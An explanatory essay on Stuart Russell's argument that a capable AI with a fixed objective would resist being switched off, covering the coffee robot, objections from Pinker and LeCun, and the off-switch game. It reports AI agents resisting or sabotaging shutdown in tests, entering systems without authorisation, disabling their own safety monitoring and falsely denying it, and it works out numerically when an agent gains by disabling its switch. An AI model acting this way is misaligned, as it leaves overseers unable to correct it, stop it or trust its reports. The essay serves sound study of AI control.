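# "Can't we just switch it off?" and Stuart Russell's reply

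## The objection that an AI can always be switched off

A common answer to worries about advanced artificial intelligence (AI) is that people can always switch a dangerous machine off. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, calls this perhaps the most common response among AI researchers. In *Many Experts Say We Shouldn't Worry About Superintelligent AI. They're Wrong*, a 2019 article that draws on his book *Human Compatible*, he argues that the response fails because a sufficiently capable machine would foresee the attempt and act to prevent it. He traces this behavior to the way people now design such machines.

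### Objectives and the standard model

An *objective*, or utility function, is what a machine's builders made it to bring about, written as a score for each possible outcome. A machine seldom knows for certain which outcome an action will produce, so it compares averages. The *expected utility* of an action is the average score of its possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability:

EU(action) = Σ P(outcome | action) × U(outcome)

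Suppose a car's navigation system has only one objective, to reach the airport quickly, and loses one point for each minute on the road. The motorway takes 40 minutes when traffic flows, which happens four times in five, and 90 minutes when it jams. Its expected utility is 0.8 × (−40) + 0.2 × (−90) = −50. The back road always takes 55 minutes and scores −55, so the system picks the motorway. A driver whose gate closes in an hour would do better on the back road, which always gets her there in time, while the motorway makes her miss the plane one time in five. The system's arithmetic is correct, but its objective doesn't include catching the plane.

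Russell uses the term *standard model* for building machines that pursue a fixed objective given to them by people. He argues that people cannot write the objective down completely and correctly, and that errors do more damage as machines become more powerful. He thinks this has already happened with social media, where companies set algorithms to maximise clicks and the algorithms learned to manipulate users' preferences. When a car's navigation system has the wrong objective, the driver can easily ignore it or turn it off. The objection is that people could do the same with any machine, however capable.

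### Turing's remark about the power supply

The idea of switching off an AI is about as old as the electronic computer. In *Can Digital Computers Think?*, a talk broadcast on BBC radio on 15 May 1951, the mathematician Alan Turing (1951) mainly defended the view that it is not altogether unreasonable to call digital computers brains. But he also asked where people would stand if a machine came to think more intelligently than they do. He allowed that we could perhaps keep the machines subservient, "for instance by turning off the power at strategic moments", but said that even then "we should, as a species, feel greatly humbled". He compared the prospect to being overtaken by the pig or the rat, but thought the danger from machines was nearer and would almost certainly come within a thousand years, if it came at all.

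Russell cites the passage as a case of Turing raising the off switch without putting much faith in it, which slightly overstates what Turing wrote. Turing grants the switch for the sake of argument ("Even if we could") and says that our pride would suffer even if it worked. He does not discuss whether it would work. Another talk from about the same year supports Russell better, because in it Turing said that at some stage we would have to expect the machines "to take control".

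Historians disagree about how seriously to take Turing's visions of the future. Jack Copeland, who edited Turing's major papers, wrote in 2004 that they were no doubt "comic-strip stuff". In 2015, Diane Proudfoot read them as gentle mockery of public panic, though with a serious edge. The press had found a pilot model of Turing's ACE computer nearly as frightening as the atom bomb. According to Oxford University Press (2018), Turing satirised the utopian view of thinking machines as well as the dystopian one. In a later reading, his jokes were aimed more narrowly at the intellectuals who stood to lose most from a clever machine, and he believed in the possibility itself. That reading has better evidence, because Turing had made much the same points in a technical report of 1948 and his well-known paper of 1950, and he is unlikely to have repeated them for that long if he were only joking.

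### Three claims under one slogan

Someone who says "we can always switch it off" may mean that people have the physical power to stop any machine. Computers need electricity, chips and repairs, and people supply all three. Steven Pinker, a psychologist at Harvard, made this point in a 2019 chapter, *Tech Prophecy and the Underappreciated Causal Power of Ideas*. He wrote that an AI that tried to seize power would remain "an impotent brain in a vat" without human cooperation. He argued that it would have to build its own processors, the infrastructure that supplies them and the robots that connect it to the world, and that it could do none of this unless people worked to give it control of vast portions of the engineered world.

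The objection is hard to fault for a computer in a sealed room, but it assumes that people can withhold the cooperation an AI needs. People connect AI systems to websites, payment services and other software because unconnected systems are not much use to them, so they give much of that cooperation before they have a reason to withhold it.

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning who then directed AI research at Facebook, argues instead from motive. In a statement Russell quotes, he sees no reason for AIs to have an instinct for self-preservation, and says they will not have such destructive emotions "unless we build these emotions into them". If LeCun is right, it hardly matters whether a machine could resist its operators, because it would have no reason to try. In *Thinking Does Not Imply Subjugating*, Pinker (2015) similarly asked of an intelligent system that might disable its safeguards,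 "Why would it want to?" He argued that being smart is different from wanting something, and that the human appetite for dominance comes from natural selection, which no machine has gone through.

Russell accepts part of this objection. He agrees that intelligence and goals are separate, and that engineers can combine almost any level of intelligence with almost any goal. He also agrees that a machine need not have a built-in fear of death. The disagreement is over whether such a machine, if given a harmless objective, could still have a reason to stay switched on.

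Pinker also claims that sensible engineers will not build a machine that nobody can stop. In 2015 he expected them to apply to robots the common sense they had applied to food processors and table saws, and he expected AI to progress slowly enough to leave "humans wielding the screwdriver at every stage". In the 2019 chapter he imagines a "Doomsday Computer" that is malevolent, universally empowered, always on and tamperproof, and his answer is "Don't build one." He supports this with the history of safety engineering. Over the twentieth century, engineers and governments used accident statistics to redesign machines and rewrite rules, and death rates from industrial, domestic and transport accidents fell by more than 95 per cent from their peaks. He sees no reason why the same people should hand control of the world to an untested machine.

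Russell's answer is that a working culture of safety consists of people pointing out how things might fail, which is what he sees himself as doing. He adds that the same culture produced Chernobyl and Fukushima. The accident statistics are also less reassuring about a fault that stays hidden, or one whose first serious accident is very large. Table saws became safer because they injured people often, visibly and a few at a time, so each injury could inform the next design. "Don't build one" is good advice only to a builder who can tell which machines will resist tampering. The worry is that an ordinary design with an ordinary objective might turn out to do so, since nobody in this dispute expects a company to order a tamperproof machine.

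Either the claim about motive or the claim about physical power could be wrong while the other is right. People might lose the power to stop a machine that has no motive to resist them, which would be alarming but perhaps survivable. But if LeCun is wrong about motive, the claim about physical power also becomes less secure, because a capable machine would have a reason to depend less on the people who supply its electricity. Safety would then depend almost entirely on the engineers.

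### What a working switch requires

An off switch can prevent harm only if someone notices the fault in time. That person, or whoever gives the orders, must also be willing to accept what is lost by stopping the system. They must be able to reach every running copy, and the system must not prevent them from shutting it down.

Two incidents in 2026 show how long it can take to notice that an AI has done something wrong. On 18 June, a research model at OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, entered a restricted statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The Straits Times' *OpenAI apologises for Australian government website hack, pledges to rebuild trust* (2026) called it the first known case of an AI agent hacking a government website. According to Gibson's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026), OpenAI discovered the breach only in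 August, at least six weeks later, and then reported it through a general email address. The responsible agency was told on 10 September, 84 days after the breach, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Notified Services Australia Months After Medicare Portal Access* (2026). OpenAI found no evidence that the model had accessed any patient's records.

In the other, smaller case, Claude Haiku 4.5, a model made by Anthropic, had been assigned to invent example tasks on randomly selected web pages and carry them out. On 18 July, it submitted a false tip through a form on a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reported that the police didn't know about the tip until Anthropic told them in October. They then found it in the site's records, already filed as spam. CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website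 received "false homicide tip"* (2026) dates Anthropic's call to 7 October, 81 days after the model submitted the tip.

Neither incident did much harm, and nothing suggests that either model resisted a shutdown. In both, a working off switch would have made no difference, because nobody who could have used it knew there was anything to stop. The Australian case also bears on Pinker's picture of engineers who test a machine before they release it, because the breach happened during internal training and evaluation, according to OpenAI's *How we will do better for Australia* (2026).

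Companies can search harder for faults, as Anthropic has. The company's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. A search of about 141,000 transcripts, the logs of what the models did, had found three. Staff found the fourth, which dated from January 2026, in August, after noticing that the search had missed a batch of logs. Anthropic then expanded the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan flagged 9.2 million, which Claude then reviewed, and it found nothing else as severe. The search was thorough and the result somewhat reassuring, but it also means that noticing a fault in time, at this scale, already depends on one AI system reading the records of others.

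Switching a system off can also be expensive. Suppose an operator sees an odd entry in a log and puts the chance of a serious fault at 2 per cent. A serious fault would do £100 million of damage, and a day's shutdown costs £5 million. The expected damage is only £2 million, so she leaves the system running, which is the right decision on her figures. But her figures may leave out damage to strangers. In the Medicare case, OpenAI could switch the system off, but the Australian government owned the portal. People sometimes accept very large losses to stop a technology, but they tend to do it late. Italy, an example Russell uses for another purpose, abandoned nuclear power in 1990, four years after Chernobyl.

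In 1951 a computer was a single object in a known room, so reaching every copy was no problem. An AI model today is a file of numbers that many computers can run at once. Its developer can stop the copies on machines it controls, but if it has published the file, it can't stop the copies other people run. Cutting the power or the network to a whole region would stop a great many copies, but it would also shut down hospitals and banks, which again raises the question of how much harm a shutdown would do. Developers can also be wrong about what a system is connected to, even on their own machines. In all four of Anthropic's cases, the evaluation's instructions stated that Claude was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had put it online. No copy had escaped, but the list of the system's connections was wrong, and anyone who wants to cut a system off has to start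 from an accurate one.

Everything described so far can go wrong with a machine that does nothing to protect itself, and better monitoring, clearer duties to report and tighter control of copies would fix much of it. A machine that resisted could undo those fixes by hiding the fault from the monitors, making itself so useful that nobody would be willing to stop it, or copying itself somewhere out of reach. The 2026 incidents offer only a faint hint of such behaviour. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) attributes most of its cases to persistence, in which Claude "works around a restriction instead of stopping". Getting around a blocked web page is far less serious than resisting shutdown, and the company judged the real-world impact minimal. Still, nobody had set out to build persistence in, which counts slightly against LeCun's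 claim. Russell's reply, that a machine cannot fetch the coffee if it is dead, addresses whether a machine with no instinct for survival would go further and obstruct its own shutdown.

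## Russell's reply that a machine cannot fetch the coffee if it is dead

Russell replies that a machine doesn't need a survival instinct to resist shutdown, only an objective that it cannot achieve while it is off. Staying on then becomes an *instrumental goal*, one the machine pursues only because it helps achieve another goal.

### From a chess robot to a coffee robot

The computer scientist Steve Omohundro made this argument about a decade before *Human Compatible*. In *The Basic AI Drives* (2007), published in a conference volume in 2008, he argued that AI systems with harmless goals can still behave harmfully. When he presented the paper in Memphis in March 2008, he used a chess-playing robot as his example. A speaker on military robots had suggested that some listeners might prefer to hear about chess machines, and Omohundro told them that even those could do harm. In the transcript,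 *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), he says that the robot will try to stop anyone from unplugging it because it can't play chess when it is off. He later used the argument against the slogan "We can always unplug it!", which *Rational Agents Have Universal Drives* (2013) describes as roboticists' common answer to nervous onlookers. In *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (2016), he wrote that his nine-year-old nephew easily explained the logic to friends, though adults in his audiences had stood up red in the face to dispute it.

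Omohundro called self-protection a "drive", meaning a tendency that "will be present unless explicitly counteracted". He also argued that machines of almost any design would come to maximise expected utility. Suppose a system prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis. It will travel in circles, wasting time and energy, and a rival can charge it for every leg. Omohundro expected that a system able to rewrite itself would remove such flaws, and he cited a theorem from economics showing that an agent without them behaves as if it were maximising some utility function. But the theorem doesn't specify what that function rewards, so an agent that ranks obeying a shutdown order above everything else is also consistent.

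Russell's coffee robot appears in *Should We Fear Supersmart Robots?*, a 2016 article for Scientific American. If a robot's only instruction is to fetch coffee, he wrote, it will have a strong incentive to disable its off switch, or even to kill anyone who might interfere. The article opens with a 1960 warning from the mathematician Norbert Wiener that people had better be sure of the purpose they put into a machine "with whose operation we cannot efficiently interfere". Wiener assumed that people could not interfere, and Russell gave a reason why the machine itself might stop them.

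Russell gave the better-known wording in an interview with Vanity Fair, saying that a machine "can't fetch the coffee if it's dead". LeCun quoted the passage in a 2019 Facebook argument with Russell, which a forum user preserved as *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*. *Human Compatible* also uses the coffee example, according to the forum summary *You Can't Fetch the Coffee If You're Dead*. In 2020 Robert Wiblin, host of the 80,000 Hours podcast, quoted the line and credited Russell when introducing their interview, *The flaws that make today's AI architecture unsafe*.

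These versions differ a good deal in strength. In the 2016 article, the machine has a "strong incentive" to avoid being switched off, while in Vanity Fair it is "going to kill you" if you threaten it on its way to the coffee. Wiblin said that a capable enough system "has to resist being turned off". *Book Review*, an essay on *Human Compatible* from the blog Slate Star Codex, presents the reply as a claim that a truly malicious AI would hide its malice. This misses Russell's point, because the coffee robot has no malice. *You can't get the coffee if you're dead*, a short reference entry, is more careful than most. It limits the argument to cases where nobody has taken countermeasures and the machine understands that being off would stop it from fetching the coffee.

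### The premises and the numbers

Written out in full, the argument has four premises:

1. The machine plans, choosing its actions by how well it expects them to serve a fixed objective.
2. It foresees that someone may switch it off.
3. Being off would defeat the objective.
4. It can lower the chance of shutdown at a cost smaller than the gain.

Suppose delivering the coffee is worth 1 to a robot, there is a 10 per cent chance that someone switches it off on the way, and disabling the switch takes time and effort that reduce its utility by 0.01. The robot's expected utility is 0.9 × 1 = 0.90 if it leaves the switch alone and 1 − 0.01 = 0.99 if it disables the switch, because it is then sure to deliver the coffee. So it disables the switch, even though its objective doesn't include survival.

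More generally, let V be the value of the objective, p the chance of shutdown if the robot leaves the switch alone, q the chance if it tampers, and c the cost of tampering. The robot does better by tampering when

(p − q) × V > c

In the example, 0.10 is greater than 0.01 by a wide margin. Several changes would still reverse the choice:

| What changes | Leave the switch alone | Disable it |
|---|---|---|
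| Nothing (the original case) | 0.90 | 0.99 |
| The chance of shutdown is 0.5 per cent | 0.995 | 0.99 |
| Disabling the switch costs 0.15 | 0.90 | 0.85 |
| The owner has a 15 per cent chance of noticing the tampering and cutting the power | 0.90 | 0.84 |
| The robot has already delivered the coffee | 0 | −0.01 |
| Shutdown itself scores 0.95 | 0.995 | 0.99 |

Russell sometimes overlooks that preventing a shutdown can reduce an agent's reward. In the Facebook debate he described a toy Markov decision process, a standard mathematical model of an agent that acts step by step in an uncertain world. The agent's only reward comes from coffee. A human may switch the agent off, and the agent has a button that switches off the human. Russell said the agent will press the button if the human has any chance of interfering, "however small". That is true if the button always works and pressing it doesn't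 reduce the agent's reward. But if pressing it takes away 1% of the coffee's reward, a 0.5% chance of being switched off is too small to justify pressing it.

Tony Zador, a neuroscientist who had just written an article with LeCun against fears of an AI takeover, objected that attacking people is risky because they retaliate. Russell answered that this was like denying that 2 + 2 = 4 because one of the 2s might have been a 3. Russell was right about his own model, but Zador was asking whether it resembles the world, which a proof about the model can't show. In *Review of Debate on Instrumental Convergence*, Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher who writes as TurnTrout, complained that the debaters should have been arguing about how likely it is that seeking power is the best plan for a given machine, or that training produces a machine that seeks it.

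LeCun pointed out that the robot has no reason to protect itself once it has brought the coffee. He is right if the task is a single cup, but people mostly want machines for continuing work. A robot that expects to bring a cup on each of the next hundred mornings would lose all 100 cups if it were permanently shut down today. If each cup is worth 1, the robot does better by giving up 0.01 to remove any risk of such a shutdown greater than one in ten thousand.

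The last row of the table reflects an objection from a forum discussion of Russell's textbook, *Artificial Intelligence*, where a commenter proposed rewarding the machine for shutting itself off. This works in principle and shows that a fixed objective does not have to produce resistance to shutdown, but the reward is hard to set. In this example it must be above 0.9, or the robot still disables the switch, and below 1, or the robot would rather be off than fetch coffee and has a reason to provoke its owner into switching it off. If the chance of shutdown rises to 50 per cent, the reward has to lie between 0.98 and 1. The designer would need to know the value of the coffee almost exactly, and Russell's central point is that designers don't know such things.

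### Ability and the AlphaGo comparison

A robot may have a reason to disable its off switch but no means of doing so. Russell mainly uses a comparison to argue that a superintelligent machine would have the means. He writes that people can no more "just switch off" such a machine than they can beat AlphaGo, the champion Go program, by "putting stones on the right squares". This is a fair objection to the word "just", because describing a winning move is much easier than finding one against an opponent that has already prepared for it.

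AlphaGo is an awkward choice, however, because anyone with access to its computers could have switched it off in the middle of a game it was winning. All it could do was place stones on a board. Switching off a machine takes one successful move, while winning at Go takes a hundred good ones. People also start out in control of the machine's electricity, chips and building, whereas Go players start from almost equal positions and can't remove each other from the table.

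Russell listed other differences between Go and the real world when he spoke with Pinker in June 2020 on the Future of Life Institute podcast *Steven Pinker and Stuart Russell on the Foundations*. A Go player sees the whole board and knows all the rules. Each turn offers a couple of hundred legal moves, and a game lasts a couple of hundred turns. A person has about 600 muscles, which can each move perhaps ten times a second, and makes plans that last for years. Russell said these differences explained why AI had done so well at Go and much less well in the world. He expected researchers to relax Go's restrictions one by one, until a general facing an AI might find that it had anticipated all his plans. He said such machines were conceivable, though not necessarily plausible.

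LeCun thinks the physical advantage will last. He argued in the Facebook debate that any machine's size and needs leave it open to attack, and that a virus can kill a person without being intelligent. He added that a second machine, built only to neutralise a rogue one, would win every time if it had similar computing power, because specialised machines always beat general ones. This last argument relies heavily on a generalisation. Yoshua Bengio, another pioneer of deep learning, took Russell to be worried that the guard machines might have faulty objectives too.

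The AlphaGo comparison fits better as people give a machine more ways to act. For example, an agent that can edit software and run commands on its company's computers can reach some of the systems that control it.

A robot's ability also affects its motive, because it has less reason to try to disable its switch if it would probably fail. In the table, the robot leaves the switch alone when its owner has a 15 per cent chance of catching it. If that chance fell below 9 per cent, it would disable the switch, even though its objective was the same. Its good behaviour under close supervision would therefore be poor evidence of how it would behave under looser supervision or with greater skill.

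### Pinker's phone, bee and car

In the 2020 conversation, Pinker called it fallacious to infer that any intelligent system must protect itself. He said his iPhone takes no steps to stop him from dropping it into a toilet. This is a good answer to the claim that all complex systems work to preserve themselves, but Russell's premises concern machines that, unlike a phone, plan and foresee shutdown.

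In Pinker's example, a honeybee dies when it stings a person, because natural selection has shaped it to serve the colony. The bee's death can serve its objective, and the same could be true of a machine, so shutdown might not always defeat the objective. LessWrong Wiki's *Basic AI drives* describes two AIs with the same goal, where the weaker might destroy itself to make way for the stronger. Similarly, a coffee robot would have little reason to resist shutdown if a faster one were waiting to take over. Pinker's example still fits Russell's account of why a machine would protect itself, because in that account survival matters to the machine only as far as it serves the goal.

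Pinker's main objection was that real artifacts have many goals. Engineers design a car to get from A to B quickly, but they also give it brakes, a steering wheel, a muffler and a catalytic converter. He thought a system that pursued one goal regardless of everything else would be unintelligent, and that nobody would put it in charge of anything important. His objection concerns what the fixed objective contains, which affects how much of that objective a system would sacrifice by tampering with its off switch.

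Russell did not address the phone or the bee. He replied that having many goals amounts to having one, because together they produce a single ranking of possible futures, and the machine pursues whichever future ranks highest. The outcome therefore depends on whether that ranking matches what people want, and he thought it never would. A designer who lists a thousand things people care about will leave out a million more, such as the colour of the sky, which nobody mentions because nobody is proposing to change it. A powerful optimiser will typically push the omitted things to extremes whenever doing so gets it slightly more of what is on the list.

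This is a strong answer to the claim that more goals make a machine safe, but it doesn't show that a machine with many goals will resist shutdown. A single ranking can place futures with a broken off switch near the bottom. If the coffee robot loses 0.2 for disabling its switch, disabling it yields 0.79 and the robot leaves it alone. LeCun had something like this in mind when he said that designers would be stupid to leave out such safeguards, just as carmakers would be stupid to leave out brakes. A penalty covers only the tampering its designers thought of, though. The robot might leave the switch intact and lock the kitchen door behind it, or take a route out of its owner's sight. LeCun would add new terms to the objective as new problems came up. But, as Omohundro had argued in Memphis, a machine has the same sort of reason to protect its objective as to protect its power supply, because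 a machine with a changed objective will no longer work towards the old one.

Pinker also said that engineers should test any system thoroughly before giving it control. Russell answered with Intel's Pentium chip, which went on sale with faulty arithmetic after billions of test calculations. He also recalled LeCun telling him that Facebook had stopped maximising clicks because clicks were the wrong objective. Russell took this as proof that a competent company can deploy a wrong objective on a global scale. But Facebook also replaced that objective, with no sign that the algorithm resisted. An algorithm that chooses posts does not foresee its own replacement, so the case supports Russell's point about bad objectives but provides little evidence about shutdown.

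The two men disagreed less than their tone suggested. Russell said he did not find it particularly plausible that superintelligent AI would destroy humanity, partly because he expected early warnings and thought people would respond to them.

### Whether current systems fit the premises

The AI agents of 2025 and 2026 are mostly language models that can use software and work through long tasks. They fit the premise about foresight fairly well, since a model that can write a plan can also work out that it won't finish the job if someone stops it. They fit the premise of a fixed objective less well, because their task comes from an instruction that another instruction can replace. Training rewards some behaviour and discourages the rest, but this does not necessarily put a goal inside the machine. Russell made a similar point in the 80,000 Hours interview when he said that two popular kinds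 of agent trained by reward "don't even have a representation of the objective at all". He meant that such an agent cannot consider whether its objective is wrong. For the same reason, it can't work out from its objective that it ought to stay on.

Training might still produce resistance as a habit if the runs in which a model got past an interruption earned higher scores. How likely this is, the second of Turner's two probabilities, can only be settled by evidence about actual models. *Instrumental Convergence*, a web summary of the research, reports that some models from 2025, including OpenAI's o3 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted or sabotaged shutdown in published tests. In October 2026 OpenAI disclosed that two of its agents had weakened the company's safety monitoring after taking routine coding instructions as permission, and that one had then falsely denied it (ABC News, *OpenAI says its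 AI agents disabled their own monitoring*, 2026).

Researchers use "resistance" to mean different things. The scoring guide in *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* (2026) counts a model as resisting if it pleads to keep running, bargains or asks for a backup copy. A coffee robot that did only these things would still have a working off switch.

OpenAI suggested that its two cases might be "benign" over-persistence, the same kind of explanation that Anthropic gave for most of its own cases, but said it had no "satisfying explanation" yet. It did not count the two cases among its most severe incidents, according to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Says Its AI Agents Weakened Internal Monitoring System* (2026). Over-persistence is a rival to Russell's explanation, though in both the trouble comes from pursuing a task and requires no wish to survive. Only in Russell's explanation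 does the agent reason that someone may stop it and act to prevent that. By OpenAI's account, neither agent did this. One was over-applying an earlier instruction not to send messages, and the other was making a program match a reference version. The false denial is harder to explain as over-persistence.

Other explanations apply mainly to the tests. A model may be playing the rebellious AI that the scenario seems to call for. A reader commenting on the study *Testing Gemini models for scheming tendencies* noted that sabotage fell when the instructions no longer included phrases such as "a powerful agentic AI", and that models that recognised a test sometimes behaved better and sometimes worse. Good behaviour in a test can therefore mislead too.

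So far people have stayed in control. In *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), OpenAI describes a model trained for long tasks whose persistence gave it more opportunities to take unwanted actions. Staff paused access to the model when they saw failures that their earlier tests had missed, and restored it only after adding new tests, monitoring and user controls. In 2020 Russell had hoped for this kind of early warning and expected people to respond this way. He would still not rely on catching each failure in time, and would instead give up the fixed objective and build machines that are unsure what people want.

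## The off-switch game and why uncertainty can make a machine defer

Russell's alternative to the standard model rests on three principles. He proposed them in *Human Compatible* and restates them in *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*:

1. The machine's only goal is to satisfy human preferences as fully as possible.
2. At the start, it doesn't know for certain what those preferences are.
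3. Whatever it learns about them comes, in the end, from what people do.

Under these principles, the objective stays in people's heads, and the machine has to learn what it is while working for them. Russell notes that AI researchers accepted in the 1980s that a machine would be uncertain about the state of the world and the effects of its actions. He can't see why most of them kept treating the objective as known. A program that recommends medical treatments, for example, doesn't start out knowing what a particular patient or her family would prefer.

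Uncertainty makes a machine defer only if the machine can learn more about what people want. If it can't, it can average over the possibilities and pursue the result as a fixed objective. That approach goes wrong when more evidence may arrive, such as a person reaching for the off switch. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016), which Russell co-wrote, built this idea into a model small enough to solve by hand.

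### How the game works

The game has two players, a human and a robot. The robot is considering an action worth U to the human. Its goal is to do what is best for her, but it doesn't know U. She knows U but can't fully describe her preferences to the robot. The robot moves first and has three options. It can act at once, which yields U, switch itself off, which yields 0, or propose the action and wait. If it waits, she either lets it go ahead, which yields U, or switches it off, which yields 0.

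Acting at once covers every way of avoiding human oversight, from disabling the switch to moving too fast for anyone to object. The model therefore treats a robot that merely fails to ask the same as one that sabotages its switch. It also assumes that sabotage doesn't reduce the robot's utility, whereas in the coffee robot's case it did.

Suppose a household robot finds a box of old papers and considers shredding them. It is 80 per cent sure that its owner would be glad to be rid of them, which would be worth +10 to her. There is a 20 per cent chance that she needs them, and then shredding them would be worth −20. If she always answers correctly, the robot's choices look like this:

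| Robot's choice | She wants them gone (0.8) | She needs them (0.2) | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shred at once | +10 | −20 | 4 |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Propose and wait | +10 | 0 | 8 |

The incentive to defer, Δ, is the expected utility of proposing and waiting minus that of the robot's best other choice. Here it is 8 − 4 = 4. For the general case, let π(U) be the probability that the human allows an action worth U. Then

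Δ = E[π(U) × U] − max{E[U], 0}

where E means the average over everything the robot thinks possible.

### Theorem 1

In the paper, a rational human allows the action if U is at least 0 and otherwise switches the robot off. Deferring to her therefore yields U when U is positive and 0 when it is negative. This is never worse than acting, which always yields U, or switching off, which always yields 0. In each column of the table, the bottom entry is at least as high as the entries above it.

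The size of the advantage depends on the alternative. Compared with acting at once, deferring avoids the losses, which average L = 0.2 × 20 = 4 in the example. Compared with switching off, it keeps the gains, which average G = 0.8 × 10 = 8. Since Δ measures deferring against the better alternative,

Δ = min{G, L}

If the robot thinks U could be either positive or negative, G and L are both above zero, and deferring is strictly better than any other option. This result and the more general one, that deferring to a rational human is never worse, make up the paper's Theorem 1.

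The robot can be very confident and still defer. If it is 99 per cent sure that its owner wants the papers gone, shredding yields 9.9 − 0.2 = 9.7 and asking yields 9.9. It still asks, but Δ has fallen from 4 to 0.2. Russell's own example in *Human Compatible* is an assistant that might book an expensive hotel. Neth (2025) works through this example in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*. The assistant thinks the booking could be worth anything from −40 to 60 to its user, with all values equally likely. On average, booking at once yields 10 and asking yields 18.

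The robot needs no special rule about its off switch. It lets its owner stop it because its only objective is what is better for her, and it expects her to stop it only when that is better for her. Earlier work by Nate Soares and colleagues adjusted the utility function directly. Hadfield-Menell and his co-authors write that the best this achieved was a robot indifferent between disabling its switch and switching itself off.

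### The value of free information

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare their result to a theorem that the statistician I. J. Good published in 1967. Suppose someone can choose an action now, or first run a free experiment and then choose. Good proved that waiting for the result never lowers expected utility:

Σ P(result) × max E[U | result] ≥ max E[U]

Each "max" picks the best available action. On the left, the person can pick a different action for each result, while on the right she must pick one for all of them. The extra freedom can't hurt, because she could always ignore the experiment and act as she would have without it. It helps if some result would change her choice. Skyrms's *The Value of Knowledge* reports that Frank Ramsey had sketched the idea in unpublished notes in the 1920s, and Torsell's *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (2024) finds another forerunner in a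 1931 paper.

In the off-switch game, the experiment is to ask the human, and the robot learns from her answer whether U is positive. So Δ is also the largest loss the robot would accept to get her answer. If asking interrupted her work and reduced her utility by 3, the robot with Δ = 4 would still ask, while the robot that was 99 per cent sure, with Δ = 0.2, would not.

Good's theorem holds only if the experiment does not alter the options. Skyrms illustrates this with an Abbott and Costello film in which Costello, told to keep a match dry, lights it to check that it is dry, which uses it up. The person must also maximise expected utility and be certain that she will update her beliefs correctly. Neth argues that real machines may fail both of these requirements, because exact updating is often too hard to compute and because designers may want machines that give extra weight to the worst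 case. Such machines are sometimes better off avoiding information.

Neth's warning about the analogy is fair, but it is less of a problem for Theorem 1. The robot in the table doesn't have to update anything, because the human's decision takes effect automatically. Deferring to a rational human does at least as well as the alternatives whatever the truth is, so a robot that chose mainly by the worst case would also defer. The warning matters more when the robot receives the human's answer and then decides for itself, or when the answer may be wrong.

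### A shutdown that carries no information

Suppose instead that the owner ignores the papers and stops the robot at random one time in five. Proposing and waiting then yields 0.8 × 4 = 3.2, which is worse than shredding at once. Deferring to the rational owner, who also stopped the robot one time in five, yielded 8. The difference of 4.8 comes entirely from whether the owner stops the robot on the right occasions.

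The same holds for any random rate. If the human allows the action with a fixed probability p, deferring yields p × E[U], which lies between E[U] and 0 and so can't beat the better of them. Her choice carries no information about U, so the robot has no reason to let her switch it off. A robot built on Russell's principles would therefore resist some shutdowns, and a designer who wants it to accept them has to make sure that it treats the person at the switch as a source of evidence.

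### How many mistakes the robot will tolerate

Real people are neither perfectly rational nor random. Suppose the owner gives the wrong answer with probability e, whether or not she needs the papers. Deferring then yields

0.8 × (1 − e) × 10 − 0.2 × e × 20 = 8 − 12e

This is above 4 only while e is below 1/3, so the robot tolerates quite a lot of error. At 99 per cent confidence, deferring yields 9.9 − 10.1e, against 9.7 for shredding at once. The robot now stops asking if its owner is wrong more than about 2 per cent of the time. In general the limit is

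e < min{G, L} / (G + L)

which can never exceed one half, since an owner who does no better than a coin has nothing to tell the robot. Neth gets a limit of about 1.2 per cent for a hotel booking worth between −10 and 90, with all values equally likely.

Another way to find the limit is to calculate how confident the robot would be after a refusal. It defers only if it expects a refusal to convince it that stopping is better. At 80 per cent confidence with e = 0.1, a refusal lowers its confidence that shredding is good to about 31 per cent, and stopping is the better choice. At 99 per cent confidence with e = 0.05, it would still be 84 per cent sure, and shredding would still have a positive expected utility.

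Neth uses cases like this one to distinguish deferring from learning. A robot that will not defer may still be willing to hear its owner's opinion, provided it can go ahead anyway. Good's theorem guarantees only that the robot loses nothing by listening. An off switch has to stop a machine that disagrees, so the theorem helps less here than the paper's comparison suggests.

In the extreme case, the robot is certain of U. The paper proves as a corollary that it then defers only to a human who is certain to make the right choice. If U is positive, deferring loses, on average, U multiplied by the chance that she wrongly stops the robot. If U is negative, the robot can switch itself off, so deferring loses, on average, the size of U multiplied by the chance that she wrongly lets it continue. (The paper prints these two cases the wrong way round.) A robot that is certain it knows what people want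 therefore behaves much like the coffee robot, even though its only aim is to serve their interests.

A machine is sometimes right not to defer. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues imagine a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. The car is nearly certain that it should drive there safely. If something were wrong with its driving, the toddler would hardly understand the problem, let alone respond sensibly. They write that it would be irresponsible for the car to show the child "a big red off switch". *The Veto Variable* (2026) summarises related work by Milli and three of the same researchers, in which a robot that acts on a fallible person's underlying preferences can serve her better than one that follows her instructions literally.

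Most people would want the car to behave this way. But the car relies on its own estimates of how sure it should be and how competent its passenger is. If either estimate were badly wrong, the same calculation would lead it to override an adult.

### Theorem 2

People also make fewer mistakes when more is at stake. The paper models this with a "noisily rational" human, who allows an action with probability

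π(U) = 1 / (1 + exp(−U/β))

At β = 0 she is perfectly rational, and as β grows her choices approach coin flips. With β = 10, the owner of the papers would wrongly refuse a useful shredding 27 per cent of the time but wrongly allow a harmful one only 12 per cent of the time, because the harm is twice as large as the benefit. Deferring would yield about 5.4, so the robot would still ask, and it would keep asking until β reached about 19.

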